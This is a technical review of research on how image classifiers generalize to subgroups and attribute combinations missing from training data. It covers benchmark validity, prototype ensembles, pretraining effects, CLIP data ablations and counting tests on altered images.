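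Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, ask which datasets in SubpopBench allow a meaningful comparison of methods. They propose three requirements for a benchmark of spurious correlations: standard training must do much worse on some groups than on others, different methods must get different scores, and two benchmarks that are difficult for the same reason should rank the methods similarly.

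For the last requirement, they need to measure how much of the difficulty comes from a spurious correlation. They train one model in the standard way and another with weights that give small groups more influence, then compare the probabilities that the two models assign to the correct labels in the worst test group:

$$K = \log \frac{P(\text{correct labels} \mid \text{reweighted model})}{P(\text{correct labels} \mid \text{standard model})}$$

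A high $K$ means that reweighting helps a lot. $K$ is 2.39 for CelebA and 1.32 for Waterbirds, the two classic datasets with spurious correlations. It is −0.01 for ImageNetBG and −0.47 for NICO++, where the reweighted model did worse than the standard one on the worst group. This is consistent with the worst group having no training examples to reweight.

ImageNetBG fails all three requirements. Its accuracies under standard training vary between groups by only 0.65 points, and its scores vary between methods by 2.16 points. The corresponding figures for CheXpert are 31.52 and 22.94 points. ImageNetBG's agreement with other benchmarks does not depend on how similar their values of $K$ are. Bell and colleagues conclude that ImageNetBG is not a valid test of methods for handling spurious correlations. They leave out Living17.

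The verdict has limited relevance to attribute generalization. If no method helps with unseen backgrounds, all methods will get similar scores, and even a dataset that measures attribute generalization correctly will fail the second requirement. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that equally weak methods could produce the same result, though they don't expect this to matter in practice. The value of $K$ also has a trivial explanation. Without attributes, the groups in ImageNetBG are presumably the classes, which are equally large, so reweighting doesn't change the model.

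The small variation between groups is harder to explain. In Yang and colleagues' results for ImageNetBG, the worst class is 7.4 points below the average under standard training. With nine classes of equal size, that gap implies a standard deviation of at least 2.6 points, four times the figure Bell and colleagues report. They may have defined the groups differently.

Their most striking example of disagreement between datasets is DFR, which is the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++. These rankings come from the idealized results with attribute labels, where DFR may have had too few images to retrain its last layer. In the main results, which don't use attribute labels, DFR has the highest score on both datasets.

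Bell and colleagues also ran the methods on NICO++ themselves. Focal loss scored highest, at 37.78%, although in the tables from Yang and colleagues it scores below standard training both with and without attribute labels. Group DRO scored 33.33% and ReSample 35.56%. Each of these three scores is exactly what three runs would average if each run scored either 33.3% or 40.0%, which supports the reconstruction above. Results on NICO++ therefore can't show which of two methods is better unless the difference is very large.

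### Diverse Prototypical Ensembles

*Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (To, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) reports large differences. Its method, DPE, replaces a network's last layer with 15 small classifiers and encourages them to rely on different features. The idea is that a single classifier tends to settle on whatever works for the most common subgroups. If several classifiers use different features, some may still work when a familiar feature is misleading.

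The method begins with standard training on the training set. To and colleagues then freeze the feature extractor, so that each image becomes a fixed list of numbers $x$. Each of the 15 classifiers has one prototype per class, a point in the same space as the features, and an image belongs to the class with the nearest prototype. The distance between the image and the prototype $p_k$ of class $k$ is

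$$D(x, p_k) = s \left\lVert \frac{x}{\lVert x \rVert} - \frac{p_k}{\lVert p_k \rVert} \right\rVert$$

where $s$ is a scale that the classifier learns. Dividing each vector by its length means that only its direction counts. The classifier turns the distances into probabilities:

$$P(k \mid x) = \frac{e^{-D(x, p_k)}}{\sum_i e^{-D(x, p_i)}}$$

If an image is at distance 8 from the "cat" prototype and 10 from the "dog" prototype, the probability of "cat" is $1/(1 + e^{-2})$, or 88%.

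The prototypes start at random positions and learn from validation images rather than training images. Training proceeds one classifier at a time, and earlier prototypes stay fixed while a new set learns. Two measures keep the new set from repeating the old ones. Each classifier trains on its own random subset of the validation data, with equal numbers from every class. The loss also includes a penalty for prototypes of the same class that point in similar directions. For $n$ classifiers and $d$ features, it is

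$$L_{\text{sim}} = \sum_k \sum_{i \neq j} \frac{|\langle p_i^{(k)}, p_j^{(k)} \rangle|}{n\,d}$$

where $p_i^{(k)}$ is the prototype of class $k$ in classifier $i$. The inner product in the numerator is zero when two prototypes are at right angles. One "dog" prototype could then respond mainly to floppy ears, for example, and another to a long muzzle.

To classify a new image, DPE averages the probabilities from all 15 classifiers and picks the class with the highest average. With only three classifiers, for example, probabilities of 90%, 40% and 60% for "dog" would average 63%, so DPE would choose "dog" even though one classifier preferred "cat".

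Nothing in this procedure favours core features. Two prototypes can differ, one responding to grass and the other to daylight, and both can misclassify a dog in snow. Because the final answer is an average, confident classifiers that rely on the setting can also outweigh less confident ones that rely on the animal. To and colleagues say they have no formal explanation of why diversity improves worst-group accuracy. As a partial substitute, they had ChatGPT describe the validation images closest to several Waterbirds prototypes, and it found themes such as large birds in flight and small yellow songbirds. This suggests that prototypes pick out subgroups present in the data, but it doesn't explain how they would handle an absent one.

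### The scores and the validation-set objection

To and colleagues apply their method to two versions of each network. One follows the SubpopBench recipe, and the other trains for longer and with stronger augmentation, which means random crops and mirror images. Without attribute labels, the worst-group accuracies are:

| Network | NICO++ | ImageNetBG | Living17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SubpopBench recipe | 35.0 ± 4.1 | 76.8 ± 0.9 | 48.0 ± 1.5 |
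| SubpopBench recipe with DPE | 50.0 ± 0.0 | 87.9 ± 0.6 | 54.0 ± 4.0 |
| Longer training | 33.3 ± 0.0 | 86.4 ± 0.8 | 53.3 ± 0.9 |
| Longer training with DPE | 50.0 ± 0.0 | 88.1 ± 0.7 | 63.0 ± 1.7 |

DPE improves every score, by between 1.7 and 16.7 points. But it learns its prototypes from validation data, and if that data includes examples of the subgroups missing from the training data, those subgroups are no longer unseen. Whether the validation data includes them varies across the three datasets.

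The objection clearly applies to NICO++, because To and colleagues use SubpopBench's validation set, which includes pairings missing from training. The gain from 33.3% to 50.0% is therefore not evidence that the method succeeds on pairings it has never seen. The gain may mean little in other respects too, since a score of 50% in every run could again come from a very small group, such as one correct answer on two test images.

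It is uncertain how much DPE could have learned about the rarest pairings. The validation set has 8,726 images, 274 fewer than it would have with 25 per pairing, so some pairings have few validation images or none. Access to validation images wasn't enough by itself. DFR, which also used them to retrain its last layer, reached only 38.0%, and an ensemble of ordinary linear classifiers scored 0% in the tests by To and colleagues. Prototypes may make better use of a few examples, but the groups are too small to be sure.

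On ImageNetBG, the objection holds only if the 7,200 validation images have swapped backgrounds, because otherwise DPE never trained on swapped backgrounds. Yang and colleagues don't specify whether the backgrounds in these images are ordinary or swapped.

On ImageNetBG, the longer training raised worst-class accuracy by 9.6 points without DPE, from 76.8% to 86.4%, while the best of the 16 alternatives in SubpopBench gained 1.4. DPE then added only 1.7 points, little more than the variation between runs. DPE did raise the weaker network to almost the same level, so the two improvements overlap heavily. The claim that nothing helps with attribute generalization is therefore too strong for this dataset. Random crops can cut away part of the background, which might explain some of the gain, but To and colleagues didn't test augmentation and training time separately.

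Living17's validation set appears to contain a tenth of the images of the training subclasses and none of unseen subclasses. The training and validation sets have 39,780 and 4,420 images, or 44,200 together. That is exactly 1,300 for each of the 34 training subclasses, and 1,300 is the most that ImageNet's training set has for any category. If so, DPE could not have learned about papillons or polar bears from the validation set, and the validation-set objection does not apply to its gains of 6.0 and 9.7 points.

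Standard training scores 27.7% on Living17 in SubpopBench but 48.0% in To et al., whose other scores for standard training all match SubpopBench's. The Living17 score is probably higher because To et al. started from a pretrained ResNet-50. They say they used one for their image datasets and mention no exception for Living17. If that network was pretrained on ImageNet in the usual way, it had already trained on labelled photographs of the subclasses that were meant to be unseen. With DPE, their average accuracy over the classes reaches 87.0%, compared with the 58.2% that Santurkar et al. measured without such pretraining.

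A comparison on Living17 provides some evidence about the last layer because it kept the features the same. To and colleagues trained three conventional ensembles on the same validation features as DPE. One combined different kinds of classifiers by vote, another trained decision trees on random samples, and the third trained one classifier to merge the answers of others. Their worst-class accuracies were 47.0%, 34.0% and 36.0%, respectively, all below the 53.3% of the network's original last layer, while DPE reached 63.0%. Using more classifiers and validation data was therefore not enough to produce DPE's gain.

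The size of the gain over the original last layer depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how sharply the classifier responds to differences in distance. To and colleagues tried four temperatures, which gave worst-class accuracies of 63.0%, 58.7%, 57.3% and 55.3%. The published score matches the highest of these. At the least favourable temperature, the gain shrinks from 9.7 points to 2.0, which is less than the sampling error for a class of 100 test images. Average accuracy stays between 86.9% and 87.2%, so the temperature mainly changes which classes the errors fall on.

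## Whether a better pretrained backbone helps

Most of the image networks compared so far start from the same backbone, a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, and differ only in how they train on the task's own data. Developers could also start from a different backbone. When Yang's team tested backbones in its benchmark, it found an exception to his remark to Nadis that nothing the team did to the network improved attribute generalization.

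### Eleven backbones on NICO++

Yang and colleagues compared the ResNet-50 with ViT-B, a vision transformer that splits an image into patches and learns how they relate to one another. They used public networks that other researchers had pretrained in different ways. In supervised pretraining, a network learns to predict each image's label. Barlow Twins, DINO and SimCLR are self-supervised methods, which need no labels and mostly teach a network to give similar features to altered copies of the same image. CLIP trains a network on images and their accompanying text.

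The pretraining sets also differ greatly in size. ImageNet-1K, the usual ImageNet collection, has 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes, while ImageNet-21K has 14 million in 21,841 classes. SWAG uses 3.6 billion public Instagram images, with their hashtags as rough labels.

Yang and colleagues trained each network on Waterbirds, CheXpert and NICO++. NICO++ is the only one of these with absent subgroups, so the results don't cover swapped backgrounds or missing subclasses. With standard training, the worst-group accuracies on NICO++ were:

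| Design | Pretraining | Images | Attributes unknown | Attributes known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Barlow Twins | 1.2 million | 33.3% | 40.0% |
| ResNet-50 | DINO | 1.2 million | 39.5% | 39.5% |
| ResNet-50 | SimCLR | 1.2 million | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| ResNet-50 | Supervised | 1.2 million | 40.0% | 25.0% |
| ResNet-50 | Supervised | 14 million | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| ViT-B | DINO | 1.2 million | 40.0% | 30.0% |
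| ViT-B | Supervised | 1.2 million | 33.3% | 20.0% |
| ViT-B | Supervised | 14 million | 50.0% | 48.0% |
| ViT-B | Supervised (SWAG) | 3.6 billion | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| ViT-B | CLIP | 400 million | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| ViT-B | CLIP | 2.32 billion | 30.0% | 33.3% |

When attributes are unknown, nine of the eleven backbones score between 30% and 40%, about the same as the 35.0% for standard training in the main benchmark. The claim that changing the backbone makes little difference holds for these nine, but not for the two ViT-B networks with the most supervised pretraining, which reach 50%. Yang and colleagues conclude that the pretraining set has by far the biggest effect on worst-group accuracy, especially on NICO++ and Waterbirds.

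No single comparison in the table is reliable. The scores have no error bars, and the worst groups may be so small that one or two photographs make the difference between 33.3% and 50.0%. For standard training, the two columns differ only in how Yang and colleagues chose among trained networks, yet one ResNet-50 scores 40.0% in one column and 25.0% in the other.

The pattern across comparisons is more convincing. ImageNet-1K and ImageNet-21K can be compared in 12 cases, covering two designs, three methods (standard training, JTT and DFR), and known or unknown attributes. Worst-group accuracy is higher with ImageNet-21K in 11 cases and the same in the other. The cases share the same test photographs, so they are not independent, but such a consistent gain is unlikely to be only luck. Moving from ImageNet-21K to SWAG, which has about 250 times as many images, raises accuracy in three of six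 cases and leaves it unchanged in the other three.

The number of images can't be the whole explanation, because CLIP pretrained on 2.32 billion images scores below both supervised networks pretrained on 14 million, whether or not attributes are known. The CLIP networks also do badly on Waterbirds, at 45.2% and 26.5%, compared with 82.7% for SWAG. Learning from captions may produce features less suited to these tasks. The training recipe may also have suited CLIP poorly, since Yang and colleagues used the same optimizer for every image network.

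### Why the starting weights can matter

Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, asked which failures pretraining can prevent. They begin with logistic regression, a simple classifier that multiplies an input's features $x$ by weights $w$ and adds up the results. With $y = 1$ for cats and $y = -1$ for dogs, a positive score means "cat", and training minimizes

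$$L(w) = \sum_{(x,y)} \log\left(1 + e^{-y\, w \cdot x}\right)$$

Gradient descent starts from some initial weights and moves them repeatedly in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, which is

$$-\nabla L(w) = \sum_{(x,y)} \frac{y\,x}{1 + e^{\,y\, w \cdot x}}$$

This is a weighted sum of the training inputs. If a feature is zero in every training input, it is zero in the sum too, and its weight never changes. More generally, let $W$ be the space that the training inputs span. Cohen-Wang and colleagues prove that, if the loss has a minimum and the step size is suitable, training ends at

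$$\hat{w} = w^* + \text{proj}_{W^\perp}\, w_{\text{init}}$$

Here $w^*$ depends only on the training data, and the other term is the component of the initial weights orthogonal to $W$.

Suppose a classifier for cats and dogs has one feature that is 1 for a typical cat and −1 for a typical dog, and another that is 1 in snow and 0 elsewhere. The balanced set of 1,000 photographs has no snow, so the snow weight keeps its initial value. Suppose training gives the animal feature a weight of 3. If the snow weight started at 4, a typical dog in snow would score −3 + 4 = 1, and the classifier would label it a cat. If pretraining had set the snow weight to 0.5, the score would be −2.5, and the classifier would label it a dog.

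Pretraining can also introduce unwanted sensitivities that persist after fine-tuning. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which a network pretrained on ImageNet stayed sensitive to tennis balls after fine-tuning on an image dataset with no tennis-ball class. A network trained from scratch on the same dataset was not particularly sensitive to them.

Where the training data does vary, the starting point has no lasting effect. If 90% of the cats and 10% of the dogs are indoors, the data determines how much weight the classifier gives to an indoor setting, and every starting point leads to the same shortcut. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore expect pretraining to help only with "out-of-support" inputs, which could not plausibly have come from the training distribution. Photographs taken at night are out-of-support for a classifier trained on daytime ones. A change in how often cats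 appear indoors is an in-support shift, because the training data already includes cats both indoors and outdoors.

### Effective robustness

To test this on real networks, Cohen-Wang and colleagues needed to separate two effects of pretraining. A pretrained network is often more accurate on familiar data, and networks that do better on familiar data usually do better on shifted data as well. Effective robustness measures only the improvement beyond that. It compares a network with networks trained from scratch, whose accuracies on the two kinds of data tend to fall on a line after a rescaling:

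$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{predicted shifted accuracy}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{familiar accuracy}) + b$$

$\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and $a$ and $b$ come from the networks trained from scratch. Effective robustness is the actual shifted accuracy minus the predicted one.

If $a = 1$ and $b = -0.8$, a network trained from scratch with 84.1% accuracy on familiar data should have 57.9% on shifted data, and a pretrained network with 93.3% should have 75.8%. If the pretrained network gets 77% on shifted data, it beats the other network by 19 points, but its effective robustness is only 1.2 points.

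Measured by effective robustness, the benefits of pretraining vary widely. Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared 78 networks trained from scratch on ImageNet with 55 that were pretrained before being fine-tuned on ImageNet. On ImageNet-V2, which closely imitates ImageNet, no pretrained network had an effective robustness above 1.8 points, although the largest had a billion parameters and had trained on two billion image–text pairs. On ImageNet Sketch, which shows ImageNet's classes as drawings, some of the same networks had large gains.

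Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, used the same measure to test which properties of a pretraining set matter. The amount of data was the main factor, while the labels, image diversity and image domain mattered much less. Their tests included the camera-trap photographs of iWildCam. The finding agrees with the gains from ImageNet-21K on NICO++ but makes the poor results of the CLIP networks harder to explain.

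### Tints, flips and sketches

Cohen-Wang and colleagues next altered ImageNet to create two shifts of each type. They trained one vision transformer from scratch as a baseline and fine-tuned two pretrained ones, including a CLIP network, in several ways.

| Shift | Training images | Test images | Type | Effective robustness from pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious tint | Half have a colour tint specific to their class, half a random tint | All have a random tint | In-support | Close to zero |
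| Class shares | Half of the classes are rare | The other half are rare | In-support | Close to zero |
| Unseen tint | No tint | Random tint | Out-of-support | Substantial |
| Flip | Upright | Upside down | Out-of-support | Substantial |

No training image of any class has the tints or flips, so they are missing attribute values, and the experiment directly supports the idea that pretraining helps with this kind of attribute generalization. However, tints and flips are simple changes, and pretraining may have included similar ones.

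Cohen-Wang and colleagues also varied the share of training images with the spurious, class-specific tint. Effective robustness stayed close to zero until that share reached 90%, where it was higher. They suggest that the remaining 10% of images are so few that the shift is close to an out-of-support one, and that a pretrained network can learn more from these few examples. At 100%, the other combinations of class and tint would be missing from the training data.

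Natural shifts seldom belong entirely to one type, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues split three variants of ImageNet into in-support and out-of-support images. They trained a classifier to tell a variant's images from ImageNet's and used its answers to estimate how likely each image $x$ is under the two distributions:

$$\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{shift}}(x)} = \frac{P(\text{ref} \mid x)}{P(\text{shift} \mid x)} \cdot \frac{P(\text{shift})}{P(\text{ref})}$$

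An image counts as in-support if this ratio is at least 0.2. With 100,000 ImageNet photographs and about 51,000 sketches, a sketch passes if the classifier gives it at least about a 28% probability of being from ImageNet.

On ImageNet Sketch and ImageNet-R, which includes paintings, sculptures and cartoons, effective robustness was much higher for out-of-support images than for in-support ones. The out-of-support images are also harder, which leaves more room for improvement, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues reweighted them to match the difficulty of the in-support images. The gap shrank but remained large. On ImageNet-V2, effective robustness was low for both types, perhaps because even the images the classifier marked as out-of-support look much like ImageNet's.

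The in-support half of this comparison is weaker. Only 162 sketches and 588 images from ImageNet-R passed the test, and sketches that resemble photographs are not typical. The synthetic shifts are better evidence that pretraining leaves biases in place, because Cohen-Wang and colleagues controlled the bias in those experiments.

If pretraining and rebalancing correct different failures, a network should benefit from both. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on satellite images, training on data from 2002 to 2012 and testing on data from 2016 and 2017. Accuracy differed greatly between regions of the world. Pretraining and DFR each raised effective robustness, and combining them raised it further. There was also little overlap between the test images on which each method corrected errors.

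### Hair colour learned from women alone

The study's experiment on classifying blond hair in CelebA comes closest to a full test of a missing attribute value. The dataset is biased in that 24% of the women but 2% of the men are blond. A CLIP network fine-tuned on the whole training set had very little effective robustness in worst-group accuracy.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues then made a training set of only 64 images. They started with 32 photographs of women and used an image editor to make a second version of each, changing blond hair to brown or black and other hair to blond. The rest of the picture stayed the same, so age, hairstyle and every other attribute were equally common with both labels. After fine-tuning on these 64 images, the same CLIP network had high accuracy and high effective robustness, even though the training set contained no men.

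Removing men entirely thus did less harm than including them with a misleading pattern. Networks trained from scratch on edited images of women were also robust, so removing the bias was enough for robustness. But they were much less accurate, even with many more images, and they generalized less well to men. As the theory predicts, the edited images removed the bias and pretraining helped the networks generalize to men.

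However, CLIP's pretraining images almost certainly include blond men. The network was also already a working classifier, with the words "blond" and "non-blond" as its classes, before it trained on any of the 64 images. Some of its success with men may therefore have carried over from before fine-tuning. This is plausible because, in the same study, a CLIP network that changed very little during fine-tuning kept substantial effective robustness even under the spurious tint, though its overall accuracy was lower.

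### Where missing pairings fit

Cohen-Wang and colleagues count the absent subgroups in SubpopBench and BREEDS as out-of-support, so under their rule pretraining can help with them. The gains on NICO++ fit this. But their linear argument suggests a different result for missing pairings.

Suppose that a training set has cats indoors, cats on grass and dogs indoors, but no dogs on grass. A dog on grass is out-of-support, because the training distribution could never produce one. In a linear classifier with one feature for the animal and one for grass, its score $s$ nevertheless follows from the other three:

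$$s(\text{dog on grass}) = s(\text{dog indoors}) + s(\text{cat on grass}) - s(\text{cat indoors})$$

Both features vary in the training data, so neither weight keeps its initial value. The loss also has no minimum, although the theorem assumes it does. Every photograph with grass shows a cat, so moving the weight for grass further towards "cat" always lowers the loss, and training does so without limit. Pretraining can set the weight for a setting that never occurs in the training data, but not for one that occurs with the wrong animal.

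Real networks can avoid this because pretraining gives them better features as well as starting weights. If the features make every dog easy to recognize, the background adds little information, and the classifier is less likely to learn to rely on it. The linear argument misses this benefit because it holds the features fixed.

How much such features help probably depends on the strength of the bias. With the 60 classes of NICO++, a missing pairing creates only a weak bias, and a network mainly has to recognize a familiar object in an unusual place. The bias is much stronger with two classes. When Kirichenko and colleagues removed both rare pairings from Waterbirds, their network's worst-group accuracy was 38.4% despite ImageNet pretraining. Neither SubpopBench nor the study by Cohen-Wang and colleagues tests larger backbones in that situation.

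Results on Waterbirds with all subgroups present in training seem to contradict the rule that pretraining doesn't correct biases. With standard training and attributes unknown, the worst-group accuracy of a supervised ViT-B rises from 49.4% with ImageNet-1K to 69.9% with ImageNet-21K and 82.7% with SWAG. Part of the explanation may be that Yang and colleagues report worst-group accuracy without comparing networks that are equally accurate on familiar data, so general improvements in accuracy also raise the score. Waterbirds also has very few training images of waterbirds on land, so it is close to the extreme case where pretraining helped with the spurious tint. Even with the SWAG backbone, DFR adds another 6 points, so some of the bias remains.

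Someone choosing a backbone will care about the accuracy itself, whatever its source. On NICO++, the larger supervised backbones seem to improve it, but they still misclassify about half of the worst group. Effective robustness matters more for deciding whether pretraining changes how a network handles the shift, but the published backbone tables for NICO++ don't include the average accuracies needed to calculate it.

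### Unseen in fine-tuning, unseen in pretraining

A subgroup can be absent from the task's training data but common in the backbone's pretraining data. A good result on that subgroup then shows that the network kept useful knowledge from pretraining, which may be all a developer needs, but not that it can handle subgroups absent from both datasets.

Living17's held-out dogs are papillons and Great Pyrenees. A standard ImageNet backbone has already learned to tell these breeds apart and only has to learn that both count as dogs. Yang and colleagues don't explain why they trained their Living17 networks from scratch, but this overlap between the pretraining data and the held-out breeds is a good reason.

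The overlap probably also contributes to the higher Living17 scores of To and colleagues. It is unclear how much, because their network, if pretrained, also learned its features from 1.2 million images instead of about 40,000. A fairer test would pretrain a backbone on ImageNet without the 34 test subclasses. The network would still train on the other 966 categories and lose very little general training, so any large drop in accuracy would come from the missing subclasses.

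Such a control is much harder for NICO++ because its photographs come from the web. A pretraining set of 3.6 billion Instagram images could easily include the pairings of animal and context that the training set lacks. The gain from larger pretraining sets might reflect better general features, exposure to the missing pairings during pretraining, or both. The 2025 tests on NICO++ by To and colleagues don't settle the matter, because they kept the ResNet-50 and so don't show how a newer backbone would perform.

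Models pretrained on synthetic data avoid the overlap. TabPFN, a model for tabular data, is pretrained on synthetic datasets, so its pretraining data doesn't include the real subgroups of a new task. To classify a new case, it compares the case with the labelled training examples and gives each example a share of its attention. The probability of a label is the total share of attention given to examples with that label.

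Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, tested a tabular foundation model in a simulation with two common groups, each making up 45% of the training data, and two rare groups, each making up 5%. When all four groups were equally common in the test data, mean accuracy across the groups was about 66%, but accuracy in the worst group was about 31%. For typical cases from the common groups, 97% of the model's attention went to examples from the same group, compared with only 23% for typical cases from the rare groups. Retraining 0.016% of the model's parameters raised that figure to 56%.

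For an absent group, the figure would be zero whatever the parameters, because there are no examples of that group to attend to. Every prediction for the group would depend on how closely its members resembled examples of other groups with the same label. Kim and colleagues don't test this case, because they define subpopulation shift as a change in the shares of groups that occur in both training and testing.

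## Tests on large models trained on web data

Testing attribute generalization requires knowing which subgroups are absent from the training data. Yang and colleagues could identify them for NICO++ by counting the photographs of each object in each context. This is hard to do for a model trained on billions of web images, because the images aren't labeled by object and context, and some companies don't disclose their training data at all.

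Captions only partly show which combinations of attributes a set of images contains, because they leave out much of what is in each picture. A photograph of a cat in snow may have only the cat's name as its caption. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, checked which nouns and adjectives occur together in the captions of LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million web images. Most pairings never occur, and even plausible ones such as "melted apple" are rare or absent.

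Researchers have found two ways around this. One is to remove a subgroup from the training data and retrain the model, which leaves little doubt that the subgroup was absent but is too expensive for the largest models. The other is to create images so unusual that the training data is very unlikely to include them, such as a rabbit with four ears. This works with any model, but leaves some doubt about what the training data contained and why the model fails.

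### Removing drawings from CLIP's training data

CLIP can classify images without fine-tuning by picking the class name that best matches each one. It does this unusually well with drawings and paintings, which many researchers took as evidence that it generalizes to unfamiliar styles. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) tested this by retraining CLIP on data with almost no such images.

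They started with the roughly 200 million images left in LAION-400M after the removal of near-duplicates. To separate natural images, which keep fine textures, from renditions, such as sketches, paintings and clip art, they labelled 19,000 of the images by hand and trained classifiers on 13,000 of those. They set the thresholds so that 98% of the validation images accepted into each category belonged there. This produced 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. They discarded the remaining 64%, which the classifiers could not place with enough confidence.

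Mayilvahanan and colleagues then trained the same CLIP network from scratch on four sets of 57 million images. The accuracies below are averages over five test sets of natural images and seven of renditions. The team had also removed renditions from the natural test sets and natural images from the rendition test sets.

| Training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
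| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million replaced with renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million replaced with renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

A network trained without renditions was less than half as accurate on renditions as one trained with them, but almost equally accurate on natural images. The style is an attribute value missing from the training data and has no misleading link to any class, so the network lost accuracy mainly because it had not learned what drawn objects look like.

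Adding more natural images did not close the gap. Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared a network trained on natural images with one trained on an equally large random sample, using training sets of 4 million to 57 million images. On most of the rendition test sets, the first network was about 0.4 times as accurate as the second, regardless of training set size. They expect the gap to persist with larger datasets, though the largest CLIP network in Yang and colleagues' comparison of backbones was trained on 2.32 billion images.

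The 17.8% is well above chance, so some knowledge carries over from photographs to drawings. Networks trained on more natural images also needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on them. But on a separate set of test images, only 95% of those the filter accepted as natural were natural, so as many as 2.9 million of the 57 million training images could be renditions or borderline cases. Without any such images, accuracy might have been lower.

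The experiment also shows why removing individual images is not enough. In an earlier study, Mayilvahanan and others deleted the training images most similar to the test sets, and CLIP still did well on drawings. With the new classifiers, they found that at least 6.4% of the pruned dataset consisted of renditions, so the network had still seen the style of the test drawings. Exposure to the style during pretraining may also explain the large gains on sketches that Cohen-Wang and colleagues found with pretrained networks.

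### More images or more pairings

Uselis and colleagues removed individual pairings of properties instead of a whole style, using simple images such as coloured digits and geometric shapes. Each image has two properties, such as colour and shape, and the network has to name both. If each property has $n$ possible values, there are $n^2$ pairings. The network trains on $k$ pairings for each value and is tested on the rest. For example, with four colours, four shapes and $k = 2$, it trains on 8 of the 16 pairings.

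With three values per property and $k = 2$, a ResNet-50 trained from scratch named both properties almost perfectly on the six pairings it had seen. On the other three, its accuracy for digits fell by about 78 points. In every dataset, however, accuracy for at least one property fell by only 3 to 17 points. This pattern would result if the network relied on whichever property was easier to detect, even when it had to name the other.

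Uselis and colleagues then increased the number of training images without adding new pairings. With four times as many images (30,000 instead of 7,500 in two of the datasets), accuracy was still 60 to 80 points lower on unseen pairings than on familiar ones. They conclude that more data of the same kind is not enough.

This result was almost inevitable because the experiment used $k = 1$, meaning each colour occurs with only one shape. If all squares are red and all hearts blue, for example, the answers "red" and "square" always go together in training, so the network can't learn which of them refers to the colour from any number of images. If it still gives them together for an unseen pairing, at most one can be right, and average accuracy can't exceed 50%. The result doesn't show how much extra images would help when the training data includes several shapes in each colour.

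Adding pairings helped a great deal:

| Share of possible pairings in training | Accuracy on unseen pairings |
|---|---|
| Up to 10% | About chance |
| 25% to 75% | 60% to 80% |
| More than 75% | Above 90% on most datasets |

This is the best evidence that networks can learn to handle missing pairings without any special method. The network was an ordinary ResNet-50, and only the variety of its training data changed. The figures are somewhat optimistic, because Uselis and colleagues deliberately used the test images to choose the best version of each network. The images are also much simpler than photographs. Still, missing pairings may be easier to handle when a dataset has only a few of them. If NICO++ in SubpopBench lacks only about 11 of its 360 pairings, its training set covers 97% of them.

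The variety also changed the features inside the network. With few pairings, the features for a red square bore no simple relation to those for other red objects or other squares. With many pairings, they came close to a sum of one part for the colour and one for the shape:

$$u_{\text{red square}} \approx u_{\text{red}} + u_{\text{square}}$$

A classifier that has learned to recognize the "red" part can recognize it in combination with any shape. Uselis and colleagues prove that if the features are exact sums of such parts, and the parts are sufficiently independent, training on two pairings per value can be enough to classify all unseen pairings correctly.

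Large pretrained networks only partly have this structure. Uselis and colleagues froze the features of CLIP, two DINO networks and an ImageNet network, and estimated the part for each value from two pairings. The best network got more than 90% of the unseen pairings right for some properties, but no network did so for all of them. CLIP was best with colour, and DINOv2, a newer version of DINO trained on more data, was best with shape. When they trained small classifiers on the frozen features, every pretrained network beat the one trained from scratch and improved further with more training pairings. Pretraining therefore reduced the need for varied data in the new task but didn't remove it.

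Larger web datasets usually contain more kinds of images, so it is hard to separate the effect of size from that of variety. Greater variety could explain why backbones trained on ImageNet-21K did better on NICO++ than those trained on ImageNet-1K, even though adding more of the same kinds of images does little to help with a style missing from the training data.

### Rabbits with four ears

Current multimodal models, which take images and text and answer in words, are too expensive for most researchers to retrain, so the evidence about them comes from testing them on altered images. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) tested 16 of these models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Sonnet 5. They used an image generator to make pictures of familiar subjects, such as a rabbit, and then to change how many of one part each subject had. They checked all 554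 pairs of original and altered images by hand, then asked the models how many of that part the subject had, with four answers to choose from.

In this task, the count is the label and the subject is an attribute. Training data contains many rabbits with two ears and probably very few with four, although it contains many other things in groups of four. The pairing of rabbits with four ears is therefore close to missing from the training data, and the strong correlation between rabbits and two ears favors the wrong answer.

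The models averaged 91.6% on the ordinary images and 49.5% on the altered ones. Sonnet 5 had the highest score on ordinary images, 96.9%, but scored only 47.5% on altered ones. Among the models shown in detail, Google's open-weight Gemma-4-31B did best on altered images, with 64.6%. People scored 98.9% on ordinary images and 97.5% on altered ones, though these figures slightly overstate how well one person would do, because each human answer was the majority vote of 25 annotators.

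The score on ordinary images doesn't measure counting, because a model that recognizes a rabbit can answer "two" without examining the ears. On altered images, models gave the usual count 39.1% of the time and some other wrong number 11.4% of the time, so 77% of their errors matched the usual count. If they had failed to see the parts and guessed among the three wrong options, only about a third of their errors would have matched it. Most of the errors therefore reflect a strong prior, an expectation learned in training that outweighs what the image shows.

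Poor perception also contributes. On altered images, accuracy was 69% when the right answer was two, but only 20% when it was seven or more. Accuracy did not fall this way on ordinary images, where models can get the answer from prior knowledge.

Alzahrani and colleagues argue that the models often register the parts they fail to count. Several changes to the images or the models raised average accuracy on altered images:

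| Change | Models | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Blurring everything except the counted parts | 16 | 4.3 points |
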